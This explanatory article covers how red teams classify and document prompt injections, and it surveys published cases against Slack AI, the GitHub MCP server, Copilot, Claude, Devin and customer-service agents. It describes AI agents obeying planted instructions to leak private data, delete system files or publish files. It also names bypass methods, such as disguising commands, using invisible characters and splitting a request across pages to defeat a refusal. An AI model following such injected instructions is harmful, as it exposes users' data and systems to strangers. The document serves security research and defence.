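# Prompt injections that defeat chatbot guardrails: how red teams classify and document them

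## What is a prompt injection, and what are a chatbot's guardrails?

A prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. The language model is the program that writes a chatbot's replies, the prompt is the text it works from, and the operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public. Some injections only produce an embarrassing answer. If the chatbot can search files or send messages, an injection may also expose private data to a stranger.

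The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. According to McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, his team at the security company Preamble found the weakness early and called it "command injection", and the open-source developer Simon Willison independently coined "prompt injection" shortly afterwards. Early accounts likened the weakness to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The comparison helps describe the attack but is a poor guide to fixing it, because a chatbot's input does not work like a database's.

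### One stream of text

A person who types a question into a company's chatbot supplies only a small part of what the model reads. Before each reply, the software around the model assembles one long text. It usually opens with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on the chatbot's purpose, its tone, and what to avoid. Users normally cannot see it. The conversation so far comes next, ending with the newest message. If the chatbot answers from company documents, the software searches them for relevant passages and adds those to the text, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. If the chatbot has tools (functions it can call to look up an order or send an email, for example), the text also includes a description of each tool and the result of any call. After reading a result, the model may call another tool, and the software adds that result too.

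All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many of the security weaknesses in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, which lets an attacker put instructions where the data goes.

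*SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, describes an intended order of precedence for instructions, with the model trainer's hard rules highest, then the platform's system prompt, the operator's prompt, and the end user's message. The model has learned this order, but nothing outside the model enforces it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that the model resolves conflicts between instructions using learned heuristics, and that no cryptographic barrier separates one part of the text from another.

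In a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the database command first and passes the user's text separately, so the database engine cannot run that text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent barrier because they only ever predict the next token. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges has tricked into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone will fully fix this one, and he advises operators to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do.

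### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the person talking to the chatbot types the injection, so the attacker needs only access to the chat window. In an indirect one, the attacker places it in content that the chatbot reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. This requires control over that content, but the attacker may never use the chat window. The victim also differs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in many indirect cases the harm falls on the user.

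David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The recruiter made an ordinary request and may never notice the instruction. Indirect injection also scales well for the attacker because, as McHugh notes, one planted document affects every system that ingests it.

A hypothetical retailer has a support chatbot that can send email and read tickets, which contain customers' order histories. An outsider opens a ticket and attaches a document containing an instruction meant for the chatbot. When an employee asks the chatbot to summarise the ticket, the software adds the ticket and its attachment to the model's input. The model follows the instruction as though the employee had given it, opening another customer's ticket and emailing that customer's order history to the outsider. Nobody has typed anything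 malicious into the chat window, and the employee still gets a summary, which may well be good.

### The guardrails, from the model outwards

A guardrail is any protection meant to keep a chatbot within its rules. Operators usually stack several, and each works from different information.

Trained refusals are part of the model itself. After its initial training on large amounts of text, developers use example answers and human ratings to train it to decline certain requests. This protection covers everything the model reads, including the attachment, but it targets forbidden content and cannot verify who wrote which sentence. Sending an order history by email is normal work for a support chatbot, so the task itself gives the model no reason to refuse. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses symbols to distinguish jailbreaks from injections. Let **O** be the set of objectives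 that the system permits, which safety training only approximates. A user who asks for an objective *o*₀ outside this set (*o*₀ ∉ **O**) is attempting a jailbreak. A direct injection asks for something inside **O** that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, so a model could refuse every forbidden request and still be open to injection. Trained refusals also miss some forbidden requests, since models can understand kinds of input that their safety training never covered.

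System-prompt rules let the operator set specific limits. The retailer, for example, can forbid the chatbot to disclose one customer's orders to another, which no general safety training would cover. But the model receives this rule in the same stream of text as the attachment and weighs one against the other, so the rule can fail. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking outside content as data made injection harder, though this does not rule it out. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, OWASP has long held that operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control.

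Input filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that examine text before it reaches the chatbot's model. Their effectiveness depends first on where engineers put them. A filter on the retailer's chat window would correctly judge a request to summarise a ticket harmless, but it would miss the attachment, which arrives later through the ticket tool. A filter on that route would see the attachment but would have to distinguish an attack from ordinary correspondence, which is hard because support tickets consist largely of requests for action. Lists of banned phrases do badly here because, as David C observes, there are endless ways to reword an attack. Filters built on language models cope better with rewording, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that attackers can target them too, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

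Output filters examine what the model produces. They suit content that is recognisably wrong from the text alone, such as instructions for something dangerous or a passage copied from the system prompt, which a filter can detect by comparing the reply with the original. But an order history looks the same whether it goes to the right customer or the wrong one, so the filter would need data on who the recipient is and what that person may see. It would also have to cover the email tool, because a filter on only the chat reply would pass the employee's summary while the order history went out by email.

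Limits on tools and permissions are ordinary code outside the model. They determine what a request from the model can do, without interpreting the text that led to it, so they can't take intent into account. If the retailer had allowed the chatbot to email only the person who opened the ticket, this email would still have gone through, because the outsider opened the ticket. A better limit would restrict the chatbot, while it works on a ticket, to the records of that ticket's customer. David C relays a general version of this idea from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, a chatbot reading the outsider's attachment would have had no access to other customers' orders, because the outsider had no right to them.

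Current advice emphasises this last layer most. OWASP's 2026 guidance, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. That seems right for the retailer, where a single access rule would have helped more than any amount of filtering.

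Permissions can still fail, even when people set them well. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, who described attacks made easier by a list of pre-approved commands, because the list included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, the agent's own output had changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Fogel also cited Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The retailer's chatbot has all three. A rule of thumb from Meta allows an agent at most two of them in any session without human approval. Fogel thought the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have made attacks work with only two present.

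### Injection or jailbreak?

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model ignore its safety rules. Definitions differ on whether a jailbreak is also a prompt injection.

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to Respan, the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August still does, classing it as the subset of direct injection in which the attacker wants the model to violate its safety protocols. This follows from OWASP's very broad definition of prompt injection as any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, which can include input from a legitimate user who meant no harm.

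Some researchers distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by how the attack reaches the model. *LocalAlign* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to resist injection, uses "injection" only for malicious commands in external data, and "jailbreak" for attacks where the input consists only of the system prompt and what the user typed. It separates the two because a jailbreaker wants output that breaks a safety policy, which is a fairly narrow target, whereas an attacker who hides a command in data could want the model to do anything, and a defence has to train for that variety. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) also classifies injection under external data sources and jailbreaking under the bypassing of safety alignment.

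Other sources distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by the attacker's objective. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) says people often conflate the two terms. It separates jailbreaks, which seek prohibited content, from injections, which exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Under this distinction, attacks on the system prompt that a user types still count as injections. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also calls them distinct techniques, but notes that each can enable the other.

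*SoK* distinguishes most carefully between "jailbreak" and "injection." It defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, which is getting past the model's own safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides instructions from an application or a user. An attack can therefore be both or only one of them, and if there are no instructions to override, it is not an injection, however the attacker phrases it.

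| Event | OWASP | *SoK* | *LocalAlign* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's typed message overrides the retailer's system prompt and draws out content the model was trained to refuse | Direct injection (jailbreak) | Injection and jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| Someone draws the same content out of a bare model with no system prompt | Direct injection (jailbreak) | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| A customer's typed message makes the chatbot recommend a competitor | Direct injection | Injection | Fits neither term well |
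| The outsider's attachment makes the chatbot email an order history | Indirect injection | Injection | Injection |

The choice of definition also changes the statistics. Iyer and colleagues extracted distinct attacks from 932 papers and classed 1,350 as jailbreaking and 267 as prompt injection. Under OWASP's definition, the 1,350 would also be prompt injections. A claim that injections are rising or falling means little unless the reader knows which definition it is based on.

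The retailer's case is an injection under all of these definitions. In McHugh's terms it is "capability abuse", because the chatbot already had permission to read tickets and send email, and the attacker did not have to overcome a refusal.

### Who looks for these weaknesses, and what a finding is

A red team is a group of people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red-team exercise typically starts with something an attacker would want, such as another customer's order history, and the team looks for a way to get it. A penetration test starts with a defined system and a fixed period, and the testers search that system for weaknesses they can exploit. At the retailer, they might spend as long on the ticket system's login page as on the chatbot. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports, under published rules about what they may attack. People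 use these terms loosely, and AI companies also say "red teaming" when they mean probing a model for harmful answers without breaking into anything.

Vassilev and colleagues list automated testing, expert red teaming and bug bounties as ways to measure how vulnerable a model is. They warn that current methods may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find, and that results go out of date as new attacks appear and models change.

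The red team delivers a set of findings. Each finding documents one weakness, with its evidence, classification, severity (a rating of how bad the consequences are) and a recommended fix. A transcript of a chatbot misbehaving is evidence, but a finding also has to identify the weakness behind it. At the retailer, the weakness is that text in an attachment can direct a chatbot that has access to every customer's orders and can email anyone. The outsider's particular sentence is not the weakness, because the outsider could reword it in a minute.

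## What have guardrail bypasses in deployed systems looked like?

A successful injection can cause three kinds of harm. The chatbot may produce forbidden content, meaning text that its operator or the model's developer has ruled out. It may disclose data to someone with no right to see it. It may also take an unauthorised action, such as deleting files or opening a private machine to the internet. Many cases combine these harms. For example, the hypothetical retailer's chatbot sent an unauthorised email that disclosed another customer's orders. The cases below are grouped by the consequence that did the most damage.

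In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) classify six published attacks along nine dimensions. All six appear below. They chose attacks that differ from one another and do not claim to survey the field. Published cases in general are not representative of all findings, because researchers write up what is new or alarming, several of the companies that publish also sell protection against the problem they describe, and few people report failed attacks. Most of the cases are also demonstrations in which researchers attacked their own accounts and data.

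Prompt injections exist outside demonstrations. *SoK* cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, and a Google measurement showing a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026. These are counts of planted instructions, which do no harm until a chatbot reads and follows them.

### Forbidden content

An early and widely shared example came in January 2024, when a customer of the parcel company DPD could not get help with a missing parcel. Using the ordinary chat window, he persuaded the company's support chatbot to abandon its role, swear at him and write a poem mocking DPD. Either the operator's standing rules or even a crude filter on the replies should have prevented this. DPD blamed a recent system update and switched off the AI part of the chat. The incident embarrassed the company, but the chatbot did not disclose any customer data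 or change any accounts.

None of the six cases in Chang and colleagues ends in forbidden content alone. The systems can read private files or run commands, so an attacker can gain more from them than forbidden content. Researchers who try to make a model produce such content also tend to call their work jailbreaking, so much of it is left out of collections of injections.

### Disclosed data

Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a leak that the security company PromptArmor reported to Slack in August 2024. The attacker, an ordinary member of the workspace, posted an instruction in a public channel that nobody else had joined. Slack's permissions kept the attacker out of private channels, but Slack AI searched everything the victim could read, so the attacker's post and the victim's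 private message ended up in the same input. In the demonstration, the private message contained an API key, which one program uses like a password to log in to another. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the answer included a link that would send the key to the attacker if clicked. The answer cited only the private message as its source, so the citation didn't lead the victim to the attacker's post.

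Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was "intended behavior". The search did work as intended, but PromptArmor's complaint was that a public post could affect an answer drawn from private messages. PromptArmor then published its findings so that administrators could change their settings. It was particularly worried because Slack AI had just begun to read uploaded files, which might allow an attack by someone without a Slack account, although it had not tested this. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, records that Slack later patched the flaw. The case is also number AML.CS0035 in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a copy of that record, classes the case as an exercise.

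Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes another attack in which a public post led to the exposure of private data. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and its MCP server lets an AI agent read and change them. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) Anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an "issue", and the attacker opened one that contained an injection. When the owner asked an agent to look through the open issues, the agent fetched material from the owner's private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public project. The pull request exposed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

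The attack faced two guardrails. The first was the extensive safety training of the model, Claude 4 Opus, but, as at the retailer, the injection called only for the agent's ordinary tools. The second was Claude Desktop, the program running the agent, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix this on its server, because the server's code worked as designed and the fault lay in giving one session access to both a stranger's text and private files. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product enforces. In August, GitHub (2025) began inspecting tool calls that involve public repositories, to stop agents from leaking credentials through them. In December, GitHub (2025) turned on a filter that strips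 invisible text from issues and pull requests, and introduced Lockdown mode, which withholds contributions from people who lack permission to change the code. Of these protections, only Lockdown mode fits the published attack. The injection was visible, so the filter would not have removed it, and the attack leaked a salary, which a check for credentials would not catch. But Lockdown mode is off unless the owner knows about it and switches it on.

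Both of those leaks ended with the session. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a worker's email, chats and documents, can also keep notes about a user between conversations. In *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a shared document could add to those notes. Copilot gave the user the summary they wanted of what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein, but it also stored a rule from the attacker. In later conversations, that rule caused Copilot to send the attacker's server passwords and codes that the user had typed.

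Copilot had protections against this. It removed images from the web previews it displayed, because a request for an image can carry data to an outside server, and the browser restricted which servers a preview could contact. But Copilot did not remove every image, and the list of permitted servers varied between versions of Copilot and was often too broad. Copilot notified the user in small print that the memory had changed. Microsoft had turned the memory feature on by default, and according to its documentation as of April 2026, memory changes were not recorded in the audit log.

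Rehberger sent Microsoft five reports over several weeks, starting in October 2025. Microsoft said it had fixed the memory route in December and the leak through previews in March 2026, and it assigned the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2026-24299. Rehberger suspects that the memory fix consisted of more model training and more blocking of suspicious documents, which would make the attack harder without ruling it out. When he retested the consumer version of Copilot, it blocked a document that had worked months earlier, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce the attack either.

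Similar flaws have kept turning up in the same family of products. According to the United Nations University, the security company Varonis reported in December 2025 another way to plant directives in the consumer Copilot's memory, and Microsoft patched it the following August. Those directives survived password changes. The Cloud Security Alliance describes another flaw, now fixed, that could expose a worker's emails and security codes after one click on a link.

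Rehberger considers the channel for sending data out the only part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" that anyone can realistically control, because an office assistant needs private data and has to read what outsiders send. Anthropic closed one such channel in 2026 after researchers got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through its web-reading tool. Willison (2026) reports that the company stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched.

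Sometimes the data leaves through a program made by a different company. In the Terminal case from Chang and colleagues, a user asked a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet, and a cell in that spreadsheet contained an injection. The assistant's reply included information from other rows, written so that macOS Terminal, which displayed the reply, treated it as a command. Terminal then made a network lookup that carried the information to the attacker. Limits on the model's tools would not have prevented this, because the model only wrote text. The assistant's developer could have cleaned the reply before displaying it, or Apple could have changed Terminal. Rehberger's *Terminal DiLLMa*, published on Embrace The Red, had already shown that the weakness was still open, building on other researchers' work on terminal programs. Apple has since patched it, according to Security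 Arsenal, though its advisory gave no CVE identifier.

### Unauthorised action

Claude Computer Use lets Anthropic's model operate a computer on a person's behalf. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a PDF of set-up steps, which the user had asked Claude to follow, could get it to run a command that deletes all the system files. The guardrail was the model's trained refusal. According to Chang and colleagues, Claude rejected the command when the PDF stated it openly but ran it when it was disguised.

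Teaching models to ignore instructions in documents is a poor fit for this case, because the user wanted Claude to follow the document. Claude had to judge which steps a reasonable person would have agreed to. Running it on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it would have limited the damage whatever it decided. Chang and colleagues do not record what Anthropic changed.

Users also deliberately install agent skills, which are files of instructions for a particular job, often written by other people. For Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* (February 2026), Rehberger took a genuine skill about security practice from OpenAI's curated collection and added an instruction in invisible characters to his copy. When he invoked the altered skill, Claude ran the command he had planted.

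Careful reading of the file should have been the first guardrail, but the injected instructions were invisible. The second was the agent's request for permission before it runs a command, which Rehberger had set to automatic approval for his recorded demonstration. The demonstration is therefore weaker evidence about a cautious user's set-up, although the GitHub case suggests that many people turn such prompts off. Chang and colleagues draw the lesson that a user may have good reason to trust the source of a skill and still be wrong about what the file contains.

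When Rehberger tried again on 10 February, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, consistently detected the hidden text and refused. He could not tell whether Anthropic had intended this as a lasting fix, and he found no such protection for skills on claude.ai, the company's chat website. He also scanned OpenAI's collection and a public hub of skills. He found some invisible characters in both, mostly from emoji, but no hidden instructions.

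Devin, Cognition's programming agent, can work on a task without supervision. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes how web pages that Devin read during its research led it to publish files from its own machine on the internet, using a built-in tool for showing people unfinished websites. Devin refused at first, but complied after the researcher, Rehberger, split the request across more than one page, which made its purpose less obvious. A filter that checks each page separately could miss such an attack for the same reason.

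The model could use the tool without a person's approval. Rehberger recommended an approval step outside the chat, where the model's behaviour could not affect it. He reported the problem in April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report within days but did not answer his later questions about a fix. He published in August, more than 120 days after the report.

### Customer-service chatbots

Customer-service chatbots have to accept messages from strangers, and some can also look up or change accounts. In 2025 researchers from the security company Zenity used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a replica of a customer-service agent used by the consultancy McKinsey. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, they connected it to a test version of Salesforce, which stores customer records. Messages from outside led the agent to hand over the records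 without any action by an employee. Agents of this type often have filters on incoming and outgoing messages but no check on what passes between the model and its tools.

*Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' own account, also reports that they found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents reachable from the internet. Microsoft paid them $8,000. They list the case as fixed because the injection they used no longer works, but a different one might.

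*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes work that earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties in a few weekends. De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bounty platform Intigriti, had presented it that year at DEF CON 34, a large hacker conference. The injected instructions mostly arrived by email, which many AI support agents read as well as chat messages. One chatbot sent a fraudulent message to a customer from the company's own support address. Other agents disclosed account details to someone impersonating the account's owner, and in one example an agent treated a forged conversation as approval for a $4,200 refund.

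Many of the guardrails that failed in these cases were ordinary identity checks that had little to do with the model, such as verifying an email's sender or asking for a one-time code. The agent's software and the mail system could identify different senders for the same message. Staff approval was also unreliable, because the employee sometimes saw a harmless version of a message while the model read something else. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say little about what the companies changed, but they note that Chrome's vulnerability programme declined to fix a related flaw in the browser's AI assistant. They also concede that most security teams would not treat a chatbot that only emails an odd transcript as an urgent problem. The finding becomes serious when the chatbot can access someone else's account.

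Assistants that serve a company's own employees can have the same problem with permissions. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at DEF CON 34, reports a month-long red-team exercise against two assistants in everyday use, one for IT and security questions and one for developers. Both worked through Slack and were connected to systems such as email and GitHub. They acted with the broad permissions of a service account when they should have used the permissions of the employee making the request.

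A chatbot can disclose sensitive data without any bypass. In Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness*, a tester repeatedly tried and failed to get a client's public chatbot past its limits. The chatbot was built to retrieve whatever a user requested from a database, and when the tester used that function, it returned a hundred rows of sensitive customer data. The client took the chatbot offline the same day. Because nothing had overridden the chatbot's instructions, Black Lantern reported the weakness as "excessive agency", a term for giving a system more power than its job requires. None of the chatbot's guardrails controlled who could see which records.

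## Which standard labels do reports use?

Red teams attach published labels to their findings so that readers can look up similar cases and known fixes. Respan's testing tool, for example, puts OWASP and MITRE ATLAS identifiers beside every finding it confirms. The common schemes cover different things, so one finding can carry a label from each. OWASP lists risks to an application, and ATLAS catalogues what attackers do. The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and controls, while MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw in software and hardware.

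### OWASP's list of risks

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP's GenAI Security Project, an open community of practitioners, maintains the list. OWASP published the current edition on 3 August 2026. Each label consists of the letters LLM, a two-digit rank and the edition year, so Prompt Injection is LLM01:2026. The edition year may differ from the year of publication. For example, the 2025 edition came out in November 2024.

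The order of the OWASP list for LLM applications comes mostly from a vote of practitioners, with incident records as a check, so an entry's rank doesn't measure how severe a particular finding is. The order also changes between editions. Prompt injection has always been first, but Respan's comparison shows that LLM06 has had a different meaning in each of the last three editions.

| 2026 label | What it covers | 2025 | 2023 |
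|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel | LLM02 | LLM06 |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs | LLM06 | LLM08 |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | Compromised models, data or components from outside | LLM03 | LLM05 |
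| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Tampering with data that the model learns from or retrieves | LLM04 | LLM03 |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs or stops the service | LLM10 | LLM04 |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Wrong output that people or programs act on | LLM09 | LLM09 |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Extraction of material in the model's input that users should not see | LLM07 | None |
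| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects what the model reads | LLM08 | None |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Passing the model's output to other software without checks | LLM05 | LLM02 |

An SC Media article produced with OWASP gives the same 2026 order, but some press accounts differ. Cyber Security News listed Unbounded Consumption as LLM10, which was its number in 2025. A red team that copied that label would point readers to Improper Output Handling, which is LLM10 in the 2026 list.

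According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP extended its prompt injection entry in 2026 to cover instructions hidden in images, audio or video, injections that persist in a chatbot's memory, and the extra damage an agent can do. OWASP's 2025 text already included a malicious prompt hidden in an image, so the addition of memory matters more for reports. When Rehberger's document planted a rule in Copilot's memory, the passwords leaked in later conversations, and the 2026 entry clearly covers those leaks too.

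In one of OWASP's examples of injection without an attacker, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect AI-written applications. An applicant who uses a model to improve a CV then unknowingly triggers the instruction.

System Prompt Leakage, LLM07 in the 2025 edition, has become Hidden Context Exposure, LLM08:2026. According to SecureFlag, the entry now covers not only the system prompt but also developer instructions, retrieved policy documents, descriptions of the chatbot's tools, and any other rules that the application adds to the model's input. If a customer got the retailer's chatbot to describe its email tool in detail, this label could apply even if none of the system prompt had leaked, depending on whether the description helped an attacker. Invicti reports that OWASP rates such exposures anywhere from informational to critical.

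An injection often needs more than one label from the list. In the Terminal case, a spreadsheet cell controlled the assistant's reply (LLM01:2026), but the data leaked because Terminal acted on that reply, which is Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026). Invicti says this category now explicitly includes terminals and programs that automatically fetch outside content.

### The separate list for agents

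OWASP has a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with labels from ASI01 to ASI10. ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the list to 9 December 2025, although the list has 2026 in its title. ASI01 is Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to do.

The 2026 LLM list is the first to state when to use it and when to use the agentic list. Invicti explains that the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that is an actor, with tools, memory between sessions, and effects on other systems. A model that drafts replies for an employee to check is a component. The retailer's chatbot opens tickets and sends emails itself, so the agentic list's ASI01 label applies.

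LLM01:2026 also still applies. Many incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists, and OWASP advises reading both, according to Respan. The division is untidy because Excessive Agency, which concerns tools and permissions, remains on the LLM list with a cross-reference to the other. A count of findings by label is therefore likely to include some injections twice.

### MITRE ATLAS and the attacker's technique

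MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics (the attacker's immediate aims) and techniques (ways of achieving them). Every identifier begins with AML, for adversarial machine learning, followed by letters for the type of entry: TA for a tactic, T for a technique, M for a mitigation and CS for a case study. The Slack AI record, for example, is AML.CS0035.

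MITRE labels LLM Prompt Injection AML.T0051. *Prompt Injection*, a web page that collects labels from several frameworks, lists it under the tactic Execution (AML.TA0005). The technique has three forms: direct injection (AML.T0051.000), indirect injection (AML.T0051.001) and triggered injection (AML.T0051.002). MITRE's *Direct* and *Indirect* define the first two much as OWASP does. In the third, described in MITRE's *Triggered*, a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets off an injection that may already have been in place for some time.

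MITRE added the triggered form only in September 2025, as part of a group of agent techniques developed with Zenity. It overlaps with the indirect form. At the retailer, the employee's request for a summary is a user action, so an analyst could defend either label. Indirect seems better, because the outsider only had to put the document where the chatbot would read it. If the chatbot summarised every new ticket automatically, and the outsider had opened one to trigger a summary, the triggered form would be the natural choice.

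LLM Jailbreak has its own number, AML.T0054, for prompts that get a model past its restrictions. A report can therefore list AML.T0051.000 and AML.T0054 together for a typed message that is both an injection and a jailbreak, without settling the disagreement over the two terms. The attachment at the retailer needs only AML.T0051.001.

Each technique also has a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence behind it:

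- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realised:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

PromptRiskDB's copy of the data from May 2026 rates the direct form "realised" (*Direct*) and the indirect form only "demonstrated". That fits the published cases, most of which were researchers' demonstrations. The level describes the technique in general, so a red team that writes "realised" next to its own finding should make clear that no criminal has attacked this particular chatbot.

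ATLAS changes quickly. The September 2025 release contained 66 techniques, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 in version 5.1.0, released that November. By February 2026, ATLAS had reached version 5.4.0. In May, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that releases had become monthly, so a version number copied from an article will probably be out of date. The website and the data have separate version numbers, which were 4.6.0 and 5.0.0 in September 2025. A report needs the data version number, taken from MITRE's updates page on the day the team assigns the label.

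### NIST's goals and capabilities

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2 E2025) is meant to give people who write standards and guidance a common vocabulary. It describes an attack mainly by the attacker's goal and the capabilities the attack requires. For generative models, it lists four goals: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output or behaviour, obtaining private information, and misusing the model for something its owner prohibits.

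A direct injection needs the capability of query access, and an indirect one needs "resource control", NIST's term for being able to change something the model will read. Anyone can attach a document to a ticket, so every member of the public has resource control over the retailer's chatbot.

Classifying attacks by goal can separate cases that share a technique. The attacks on Slack AI and Claude Computer Use were both indirect injections, but in NIST's terms the Slack leak is a privacy attack and the deletion of system files in the Claude case is an availability attack.

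NIST's index numbers begin with NISTAML. *Prompt Injection* lists NISTAML.018 for prompt injection, and the taxonomy has a separate number, NISTAML.015, for indirect prompt injection. For the 2023 edition, the same page cites only section 3.3, so older reports may have no index number.

On 9 November 2026 NIST posted a draft by Maia Hamin, SP 2400-102 E2026, with the same title as the 2025 taxonomy. Its abstract describes a similar arrangement by goals, capabilities and knowledge. E2025 is the safer edition to cite for now because the draft may still change, but a report needs to give the designation because both documents have the same title.

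### CWE-1427 and the underlying weakness

MITRE also maintains CWE, a list of numbered types of flaw. CWE numbers are easy to confuse with CVE numbers, which identify a particular flaw in a particular product, such as CVE-2026-24299 in Copilot.

The entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting. MITRE's *CWE-1427* defines the weakness as a fault in how a product builds prompts from outside data, which leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and MITRE added it to the list that November. MITRE calls "prompt injection" an "attack-oriented term", whereas the entry describes a weakness that exists whether or not anyone attacks the product.

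The entry is listed under CWE-77, the general entry for command injection, and so keeps the early comparison with attacks on ordinary software. Its advice also comes from that comparison. MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective, which is hard to reconcile with David C's point that attackers can reword an injection endlessly. A red team can use the label without repeating that recommendation.

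MITRE also warns that CWE-1427 may be the wrong label if the main problem is jailbreaking, or a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, because "the root cause might be a different weakness". MITRE gives indirect injection as an example of such a prompt, so the caveat covers cases like the retailer's, for which most people would choose CWE-1427.

People who file public vulnerability records deal with this by using two labels. GCVE's record for Eclipse Theia, a programming environment, covers a flaw that could let a malicious project replace the AI's system instructions. It lists CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which is for including functionality from an untrusted source. A November 2026 record at CIRCL covers a flaw in Amazon's Kiro Web that could let crafted content make an agent run commands on a subscriber's hosted machine. It lists CWE-1427 and CWE-78, which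 is for operating-system command injection. In both records, the second label is for a type of flaw that programmers already knew how to look for.

More labels do not necessarily make a report more useful. *Prompt Injection* maps the attack to six CWE entries, including CWE-77, which CWE-1427 already implies. Another is CWE-1426, which MITRE reserves for products that fail to check a model's output against their own policy. It fits the Terminal case well, but engineers who saw it on a finding with harmless output would look in the wrong part of the code.

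### Matching the schemes, and stating versions

A table that matches the categories of one framework to those of another is a crosswalk. In the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list, each entry had its own links to related frameworks. The 2026 edition replaces them with a single appendix, which matches all ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti names them:

- MITRE ATLAS, MITRE ATT&CK and CWE
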